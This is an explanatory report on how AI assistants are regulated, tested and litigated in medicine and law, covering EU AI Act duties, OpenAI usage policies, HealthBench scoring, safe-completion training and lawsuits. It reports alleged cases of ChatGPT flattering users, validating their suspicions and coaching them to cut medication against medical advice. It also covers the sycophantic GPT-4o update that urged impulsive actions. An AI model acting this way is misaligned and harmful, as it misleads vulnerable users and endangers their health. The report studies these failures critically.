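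The duties for high-risk systems depend on a system's purpose. They apply to listed uses, including hiring, education and credit, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The list includes software that prioritises emergency patients and software that helps judges research the law, but not software for ordinary research at a law firm. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, design it for human oversight and monitor it after release. Together, these duties come close to domain-specific assurance.

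If a hospital starts using a general-purpose assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first, Article 25 of the EU AI Act treats the hospital as the provider of a high-risk system. The lab must normally supply information and technical access, but it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system. The lab's terms can therefore leave the hospital responsible for assuring a model it did not build, with less information about it.

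The EU has postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the law's effective date as 27 July 2026. The high-risk dates below come from Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), and the date for marking AI-generated content comes from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

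| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Without the delay, providers of systems for the listed uses would have had to comply from August 2026, as the National Law Review reported. The delay gives a standards committee time to specify how companies can meet the requirements. It also means the EU's rules for general models apply more than a year before its AI rules for high-risk uses. In the meantime, the EU's older medical device law still covers medical software, but that law also depends on the maker's intended purpose. The Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that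 oversees general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Who may offer licensed advice

OpenAI's own rules have also changed who is responsible for professional advice. After OpenAI stopped approving applications in 2022, it relied on a usage policy that it has rewritten several times.

| Version | Rule on professional advice | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | No tailored legal or financial advice without a qualified person's review, and no telling people whether they have a health condition or how to treat one | All users |
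| January 2024 | Tailored legal, health or financial advice requires a qualified professional's review and a disclosure about AI | Developers using the API |
| October 2025 | No tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved | All users |
| November 2026 | The same condition, plus a ban on implying that the AI has professional credentials | People who build or offer tools that advise others |

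The 2023 version of OpenAI's policy was strictest about health. It allowed tailored legal advice if a qualified person reviewed it, but the health rule had no such exception. Consumer products in medicine, finance and law also needed a disclaimer. In January 2024 the company separated its universal rules from its rules for people building on its models (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). The October 2025 version put the advice clause back into a single policy for every product.

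The latest wording, in force since 20 November 2026, applies to "building or offering AI tools" for others. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own tenancy dispute no longer appears to break the rule, but a start-up that uses the same model to advise tenants must involve a licensed professional. OpenAI gives tenants much the same service through ChatGPT, but the policy sets conditions only for OpenAI's customers. The company's summary of the changes, *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), mentions clearer requirements for high-stakes uses but not the narrower advice clause.

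The November policy also requires human review when AI automates high-stakes actions in law, medicine and other sensitive areas. OpenAI will consider exceptions to some prohibitions for individual partners, based on who they are, what they propose and what safeguards they have. This process resembles the old use-case review, which covered every application.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach. Its August 2025 policy kept the 2023 requirements that consumer products in fields such as law and healthcare include professional review and disclose that AI was involved. Such rules leave this work to the businesses that use the models. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson advised these businesses to require licensed professionals to oversee all professional recommendations, and not to market AI tools as a source of regulated professional guidance.

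### Does the model behave differently?

When OpenAI published the October 2025 version, social media posts said ChatGPT would stop giving legal and medical advice. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, called this "not true" and said the clause was not new, according to techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*, which reproduces a report by The Verge. OpenAI also said the model's behaviour "remains unchanged", as quoted in the forum thread *ChatGPT's usage terms now forbid it from giving legal and medical advice*.

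That statement has some outside support. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and interpreted the update as part of an effort to limit OpenAI's liability. The newsletter of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 likewise described the company as getting nervous about liability. A commenter in the forum thread was more sceptical, suggesting that someone in the legal department may have changed the wording without executives knowing.

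In this case, the clause assigned responsibility without changing the answers. Usage policies do sometimes shape model behaviour, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow its content policies. But the advice clauses depend on facts the model doesn't have access to, such as whether a lawyer will read a draft before the client does. Training a model to recommend seeing a lawyer doesn't ensure that one is involved.

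### Can anyone assure a system without a stated purpose?

Some critics think that a general-purpose system can't be made safe by assigning responsibility for it more carefully. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an AI system is safe depends on who uses it, for what, and in what setting.
2. To show that it is safe, someone therefore has to specify those things and test the system under those conditions.
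3. A general-purpose assistant has no such specification.
4. So nobody can show that a general-purpose assistant is safe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended the first premise in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email can look just like ordinary marketing, with the malicious part on the website it links to, so a model asked to write the email lacks the information to distinguish one from the other. The premise has an exception, though. A model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon is safe in that respect in every setting, and a lab can look for evidence of this without knowing how customers will use the model.

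The second premise is standard in safety engineering. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed that AI evaluators borrow from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car is meant to drive, such as motorways in dry weather. A good record in those conditions is little evidence of how the car will perform on icy village streets. Unless the conditions of use are defined, evaluators don't know which hazards to look for or when they have tested enough.

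The third premise is central to *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's critique of the ideologies they see behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. They argued that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, and urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

One reply is that labs can test the most common uses and leave the rest to deployers, the organisations that put the model to use. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this position than to Gebru and Torres's, because they want many defences placed downstream, where people know the context. A hospital can see who is asking for a dose, and an email provider can check where a link leads. The reply also weakens the third premise, because a lab that can't list every use can still see which ones are frequent and publish a specification and test results for each of those.

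Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a day and the lab has tested the uses that make up 95% of them. The other 5 million conversations involve untested uses. The lab can leave those to deployers when a hospital or law firm is in charge, but when someone at home asks about their medication, the lab is the only deployer. Doctors can put drugs to some untested uses, since they may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but the drug must have passed trials for at least one use, and a doctor takes responsibility for the choice.

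The critics' argument is a sound objection to the claim that an assistant is safe for every use. It doesn't rule out showing that an assistant is safe for particular uses, and it doesn't justify neglecting uses that a lab knows are common. If ChatGPT receives millions of questions about medicines, OpenAI can study those questions whether or not it describes ChatGPT as a medical product in its terms.

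### Lawsuits over legal and medical advice

Plaintiffs in several 2026 lawsuits want courts to hold OpenAI responsible for uses its terms disclaim. Their accounts are allegations.

The legal case is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in a federal court in Chicago. The insurer alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later asked her lawyer about reopening it (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). He told her she had signed away that right. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been gaslighting her. ChatGPT agreed that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write her filings. The complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements in the reopened case alone, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon is seeking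 $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), and that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). It also called ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but said it cannot have the knowledge or intent the claims require. Kalish thought OpenAI was trying to benefit from two conflicting positions. Nippon answered that product liability law makes a company responsible for its tool, and cited OpenAI's own description of the agents in the Hugging Face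 incident as going to extreme lengths to reach a goal.

The choice of statute may matter as much as these arguments. Kalish considers Illinois's 1917 law against corporations providing legal services the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals. A ruling for OpenAI might therefore leave open whether a chatbot company can violate the 1917 law. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

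Four other suits concern health.

| Plaintiff's side | What ChatGPT allegedly did | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Turner-Scott family, May 2026 | Recommended drug doses | A fatal overdose |
| Scott Winters, July 2026 | Advised him to stay in a recliner despite dizzy spells | A pulmonary embolism, which he survived |
| David Rosenthal, reported October 2026 | Helped him choose medications and doses, and reassured him when he ignored his doctor | A mental health crisis that put him in hospital |
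| Bowen Wan's family, October 2026 | Coached her on reducing her epilepsy medication | A fatal seizure |

The Turner-Scott complaint alleges defective design, negligence and the unlicensed practice of medicine, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's personal medical advice went against the safety metrics OpenAI uses to assess its own models. OpenAI responded that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that it no longer offers. If courts accept this kind of argument about safety metrics, a lab's tests could become evidence against it, which might discourage labs from publishing them. A lab that did no testing could still face a negligence claim.

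Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes several hundred messages of personalised, inaccurate medical advice. In one, ChatGPT allegedly told Winters that his symptoms would count as serious only after 8 to 10 more episodes. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported Winters' claim that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of public safety. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* relayed a claim that the suit was the first of its kind, although the Turner-Scott family had sued two months earlier.

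Rosenthal's account comes from CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and was sending and receiving more than 1,500 messages a week by 2025. When she asked about cutting her pills without telling her doctor, the chatbot allegedly said she could "absolutely do that" and called the practice common. Several medical professionals said they had never heard of the term it used.

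These reports describe complaints rather than rulings, and the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the advice caused the harm. Product liability could still cover more uses than device law, because a maker may be liable for uses it should have foreseen as well as those it intended. A disclaimer about diagnosis is a weaker defence if the company knew many people asked its product for diagnoses. Winters has also asked the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, until independent evaluators have reviewed its safety.

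## 2025: Labs move from refusing health questions to grading the answers

OpenAI's terms disclaim any use of its services for diagnosis or treatment, but by early 2025 its newest models almost never added a similar warning to their answers. That year OpenAI published a test of how well models answer health questions, and worked with clinicians to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. By early 2026, more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

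### The disappearing disclaimer

For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked 17 language models 500 medical questions and showed 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs to 14 models that can interpret images. They submitted each item three times and searched the answers for disclaimers.

An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. A recommendation to see a doctor was not enough, so an answer that sent someone with chest pain straight to hospital could count as having no disclaimer. Terrible advice would still count as having one if it included a standard warning. The study did not measure refusals or harm.

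| Models' release year | Text answers with a disclaimer | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash at 57.2% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The decline was less steady than it appears from these averages. The 2022 figure comes from one model, and without Gemini 1.5 Flash the 2024 average would be a little over 1%. Sharma and colleagues also tested every model in early 2025 through the companies' APIs, so they didn't observe what ChatGPT's users saw in 2022. For images, they report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But their figures for the four 2025 models average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 69% of its X-ray answers.

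The older warnings were mostly missing where a wrong answer would be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a warning to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, such as those about digoxin.

Pressure to attract users may explain the decline in disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that text models may prioritize fluency and engagement, and a company competing for users has an obvious reason to drop a sentence that makes every answer longer and less confident. Another possible explanation is that the answers improved. Among the image models, the more accurate ones added fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but newer models tended to be both more accurate and less cautious, so one change may not have caused the other. Companies may also have decided that people ignored the warnings and that removing them would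 do little harm. The study didn't test whether anyone read them, and Sharma and colleagues could not see which design changes caused the decline.

Whatever the reason, patients lost a reminder that no one had shown to work as a safeguard. The same disclaimer applies to a right dose and a wrong one, so it doesn't help patients tell them apart.

### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

OpenAI described its safe-completion method in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the problem with refusal training by comparing two requests for the same details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which the user can disguise.

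With safe completion, training concentrates on what the answer contains. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well a response complies with OpenAI's content policy and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

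reward = helpfulness × safety

In this invented example, the request is borderline.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General answer with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Refusal training would have favoured the bare refusal if OpenAI's policy classed the request as unsafe. When answers are graded, the bare refusal does worst, even though it is perfectly safe. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether a user wanted advice or instructions to whether the response would make harm materially easier.

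Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Since those two models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completion was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe as the other version on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about wrongdoing.

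Safe-completion training also made the safe responses more helpful, especially to malicious requests, where the gain was more than one point on a four-point scale. But a model could gain one point just by giving general safety information, which scored 2, instead of a bare refusal, which scored 1. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provided better evidence. When they compared the two smaller models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

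The topics Yuan and colleagues name are wrongdoing, sexual content, hate and private information, and none of their tests was medical. As with refusal scores, an answer with a wrong digoxin dose could get full marks for safety unless a policy covered the error, though the error might lower its helpfulness score. Safe completion gives users more answers, which makes it more important to check that they are correct.

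Anthropic was moving in the same direction. According to Yuan and colleagues, the company's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring responses that comply with policy and are more helpful, but does not explicitly combine the two in one score. Google's change is visible mainly in its models' behaviour. Gemini kept medical disclaimers longer than its competitors did, but Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to only 2.1% of text answers. Research on gentler refusals has continued outside these companies' products. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the decision to refuse but steers the refusal toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

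### How HealthBench scores an answer

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, its public test of medical answers. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a patient or clinician that the model has to answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI produced the conversations partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people try to expose models' weaknesses. OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria used for grading.

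Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe things an answer should not do:

score = points for every criterion met, including negative ones ÷ all the positive points available

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) grade an answer to a clinician's question about a haemophilia patient with falling blood pressure and a joint bleed that won't stop. The answer came from DR. INFO, a clinical assistant made by their own company, Synduct.

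| Criterion | Worth | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer earned −3 points out of a possible 25, or −12%. The official method averages the scores across all conversations and replaces only a negative average with zero, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Synduct's paper instead describes replacing each negative score with zero, which can raise the average but never lower it. Two conversations that scored −12% and 80% would average 34% by the first method and 40% by the second. Synduct reports that DR. INFO scored 68% on HealthBench's hardest conversations and GPT-5 scored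 46%, but part of that lead may come from the scoring method.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark, describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning that points earned can offset points lost, as they can on Harvey's BigLaw Bench. An answer loses 8 points for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. If it also earns 20 of the 24 positive points available, it scores 50%, the same as a safe but incomplete answer that earns 12.

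Because the criteria are public, outsiders can separate these cases. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI summaries that appeared above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained one.

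### Checking the grader against doctors

GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, because paying doctors to grade every new model would be slow and expensive. To test GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The doctors marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgements, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them that often. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". A grader that marked everything as met would score about 0.44, and a perfect one would score 1.

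GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, against 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. The model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but that isn't a high standard, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

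The comparison also covered only 34 criteria, each used in many conversations, whereas most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation. Agreement on a general criterion, such as whether an answer clearly recommends emergency care, is weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 can spot a wrong dose. Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, worried that the grader and the tested model might make the same mistakes. In comments relayed by HealthDay, he wanted wider human review and separate results for different patient groups before anyone used HealthBench to support safety claims.

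Even replacing one competent grader with another changes the results. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that switching graders lowered an OpenAI model's score by 6.4 points on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians validated, but raised its scores on the full test and the hard subset.

### What HealthBench can't show about patients

OpenAI reported that scores rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5's thinking version, from 32.0% to 67.2% on HealthBench, from 0.0% to 46.2% on its hard subset, and from 88.7% to 95.7% on HealthBench Consensus. This is great progress in one year, but the scores don't measure how often answers were harmful. A score of 67.2%, for example, doesn't mean that a third of the answers were dangerous.

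Each HealthBench test ends when the model answers. A real patient might leave out an important symptom, misread the advice, or follow only the part they like. According to *ClinConsensus*, OpenAI has not reported how many of the conversations represent patients and how many represent professionals, so it's hard to tell which group the average score mainly reflects. *GAPS* (2025) adds that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence behind them.

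Specialists still had good reason to welcome it. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading against physician-written criteria was "a very good way" to evaluate answers. He also valued the focus on situations outside hospitals and clinics, where most of ChatGPT's health questions presumably arise.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing about an answer were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked necessary context or was ambiguously worded. Real uncertainty in the medicine made no difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But the finding is relevant to products without a stated use, because a maker that states a use specifies some of that context, such as who is asking and what care they can reach.

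### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI's work on mental health began less deliberately, with an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too ready to agree. Its replies flattered people, but they also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but it used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. This is some of the best direct evidence for the displacement claim, because it shows that the release process prioritized preventing misuse over preventing the model from misleading users.

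OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It also acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" had not been a primary focus, and said this would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it conceded that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

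### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the April suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They accused the company of making design choices that put engagement ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI said some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations. A test that grades a single reply would miss that kind of failure.

The family amended its complaint in October. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, describes the changes it alleges in OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT:

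- In July 2022, the model was to refuse to discuss self-harm.
- In May 2024, it was to stay in the conversation but not encourage or enable self-harm.
- In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off a new list of disallowed content but kept the rule against encouraging it.

Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called the relaxation an intentional decision to "prioritize engagement". He also alleged that OpenAI had cut months of testing to a week to launch GPT-4o before Google's Gemini. OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment, and the allegations remain unproven. The families' lawsuits were still before a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

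There is a reasonable case for abandoning the 2022 rule, because a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, and a model that keeps talking with them can direct them to a helpline. But a company that replaces refusals with conversations has to find out how those conversations go, including after several hundred messages.

### Clinicians enter the training process

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and add parental controls. It deployed an updated GPT-5 on 3 October and published the results later that month. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's responses. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in three areas, had outside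 experts review its definitions, and trained the model to follow the guides.

The results come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A response is undesired if it does not fully meet the guides or if clinicians judged it inadequate.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
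| Users showing possible signs in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in actual use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test: August GPT-5, then the update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The percentages of users are small, but the numbers of people are not. Out of 500 million weekly users, 0.15% is 750,000.

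All three kinds of measurement show an improvement, so a real one is likely, but its size is less certain. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, and the clinicians who rated the responses came from the same network as those who had written the ideal ones. The raters agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. For actual use, OpenAI published the relative fall but not the starting rate, so a 65% fall could be from 20% of responses to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

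Rarity also makes these conversations harder to detect reliably, as it does with questions about overdoses. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI warned that its figures might change significantly as its methods improved. The figures also don't measure whether the people in these conversations were better off afterwards.

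The work had a lasting effect on how OpenAI tests models before release. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI was still developing better tests for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August. Its standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies for future models. OpenAI later studied risks that become clear only over the course of a conversation, and considered extending similar methods to biology and cybersecurity. This would reverse the usual order, in which labs developed their most careful tests for weapons first.

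### A field without a stated use

The following table compares both projects with the parts of domain-specific assurance.

| Part of assurance | HealthBench | Mental health work |
|---|---|---|
| A stated use, with stated users | No | No, but it names three kinds of situation |
| A list of hazards | Only through the grading criteria | Yes, with detailed guides |
| Tests with intended users | No | No, though OpenAI estimated behaviour in real conversations |
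| Limits where evidence is missing | No | Partly, by sending sensitive conversations to other models |
| Monitoring after release | No | Yes |

HealthBench is a health-specific evaluation of products that have no stated use. It can show that one model answers health questions better than another, but no score establishes that a model is safe enough for a given group of patients. OpenAI's mental health work comes much closer to assurance, because the company listed hazards, tested for them, changed the product and kept measuring. But OpenAI didn't set an acceptable failure rate, and it studied a few dangerous situations rather than a particular use of the product.

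In 2025, OpenAI helped study one specific use of AI. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a deployment with the healthcare provider Penda Health in which clinicians who used an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That result applies to clinicians using that tool and can't be transferred to someone at home asking ChatGPT about chest pain.

The order of events suggests that OpenAI had different motives for HealthBench and its mental health work. OpenAI changed its release tests after a public failure, and expanded its mental health work while it faced a lawsuit. HealthBench came out three months before the Raines sued. OpenAI's Karan Singhal said the benchmark was partly for healthcare organisations that needed "high-quality evidence" about what models could do. These organisations are also potential customers for a general model, which gave OpenAI a commercial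 reason to measure its medical answers.

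## 2026: Labs sell health and legal products of their own

In January 2026 OpenAI launched a health service for consumers and, a day later, a product for hospitals. Both ran on its general models. OpenAI later released three figures for how often doctors judged the output of its health products to be safe. All three were 99% or higher, and all came from products for health professionals. OpenAI gave no such figure when it launched the consumer service, whose users often have nobody to check its answers.

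### OpenAI's health products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January as a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records, Apple Health and other apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), people could use it to understand test results, prepare for appointments and compare insurance options, but it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI admitted a small group from a waitlist and excluded people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. As evidence of quality, the company cited HealthBench and over 600,000 pieces of feedback on its models' answers from more than 260 physicians, but it gave no score or error rate.

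Among people with access to the separate health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), because health came up while they were planning meals or doing something else. When OpenAI opened the service to US adults on 23 July, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. The health product has thus partly merged back into the general-purpose assistant, and a restaurant recommendation can now depend on someone's medical record. This is convenient, but it makes assurance harder, because a separate space at least marks out which conversations to test and monitor.

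The hospital product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, answers clinicians' questions with references and drafts documents such as discharge summaries. OpenAI (2026) named Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among the first customers. The product's service terms rule out using it to analyse scans or heart tracings. According to OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, the company added new plugins, improved clinical answers and agents that operate other software on 16 November.

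| Product | Users | Safety evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, 7 January | Consumers on a waitlist | HealthBench and physicians' feedback, with no figures |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare, 8 January | Hospitals | Several rounds in which physicians tried to provoke failures, with no safety rate |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Individual US clinicians, free of charge | Doctors rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate |
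| Health in ChatGPT, 23 July | US adults | Physicians "extensively tested" it, with no figures |
| Link to hospital records, 1 September | Hospitals | Physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe |
| Agents that operate other software, 16 November | Hospitals, clinicians and developers | Reviewers rated 99% of the work clinically safe |

The 99.6% figure comes from 6,924 conversations in which physician advisors tried the product during their daily work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. This is a good way to test a product for doctors, because the testers are its intended users and bring their own questions. But doctors can overlook errors in answers that look right, as Hippocratic AI's nurses could.

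The September figure comes from OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses, such as checking a patient's medications or preparing for a visit. The figure implies that about 39 of those ratings were not "safe." OpenAI didn't define "safe" or describe the failures in the announcement, so a hospital can't tell whether they were minor omissions or dangerous doses.

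### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also sells healthcare and legal tools. The test results in its September system card describe its general models, as does the BigLaw Bench score that Fortune reported in May when the company expanded its legal tools. Neither shows how often a lawyer using those tools would file something false.

Google's published medical work has mostly been research, such as AMIE, and models for developers to build on, such as MedGemma. Its closest equivalent to OpenAI's consumer service is the personal health agent that outperformed Gemini, despite the safety gaps Diaz reported.

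### What the 99% in November measured

The November agents use hospitals' existing software by clicking and typing. In an example from OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), a clinician recommends an MRI, and somebody has to copy information from the patient's record into an insurer's website to get the scan authorised. OpenAI announced results on performance, safety and cost for this kind of clinical and administrative work.

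Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reported how GPT-6 Astra handled simulated clinical inbox tasks in an electronic health record. In one task, it read notes about a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver. It left the message unsent and the chart notes unsigned so that a clinician could approve them. Reviewers rated the work 99% clinically safe across 325 tasks, and physicians called it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments.

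Pennic described the 99% both as a rating across tasks and as a share of the model's actions. If a task takes 20 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, about 18% of tasks will contain an unsafe action (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). If the 99% refers to whole tasks, about three of the 325 were unsafe, though with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.7%.

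A hospital would also need to know what the reviewers counted as unsafe. They might have counted only wrong statements, or also omissions, such as failing to ask whether the child has kidney disease. They might have passed a bad draft because they expected a clinician to correct it.

If a hospital group used the agent for 10,000 inbox messages a day and 1% of its drafts were unsafe, clinicians would receive 100 unsafe drafts a day, or between 20 and 270 given the uncertainty in the sample. If they caught 90 of the 100, the other ten would reach patients.

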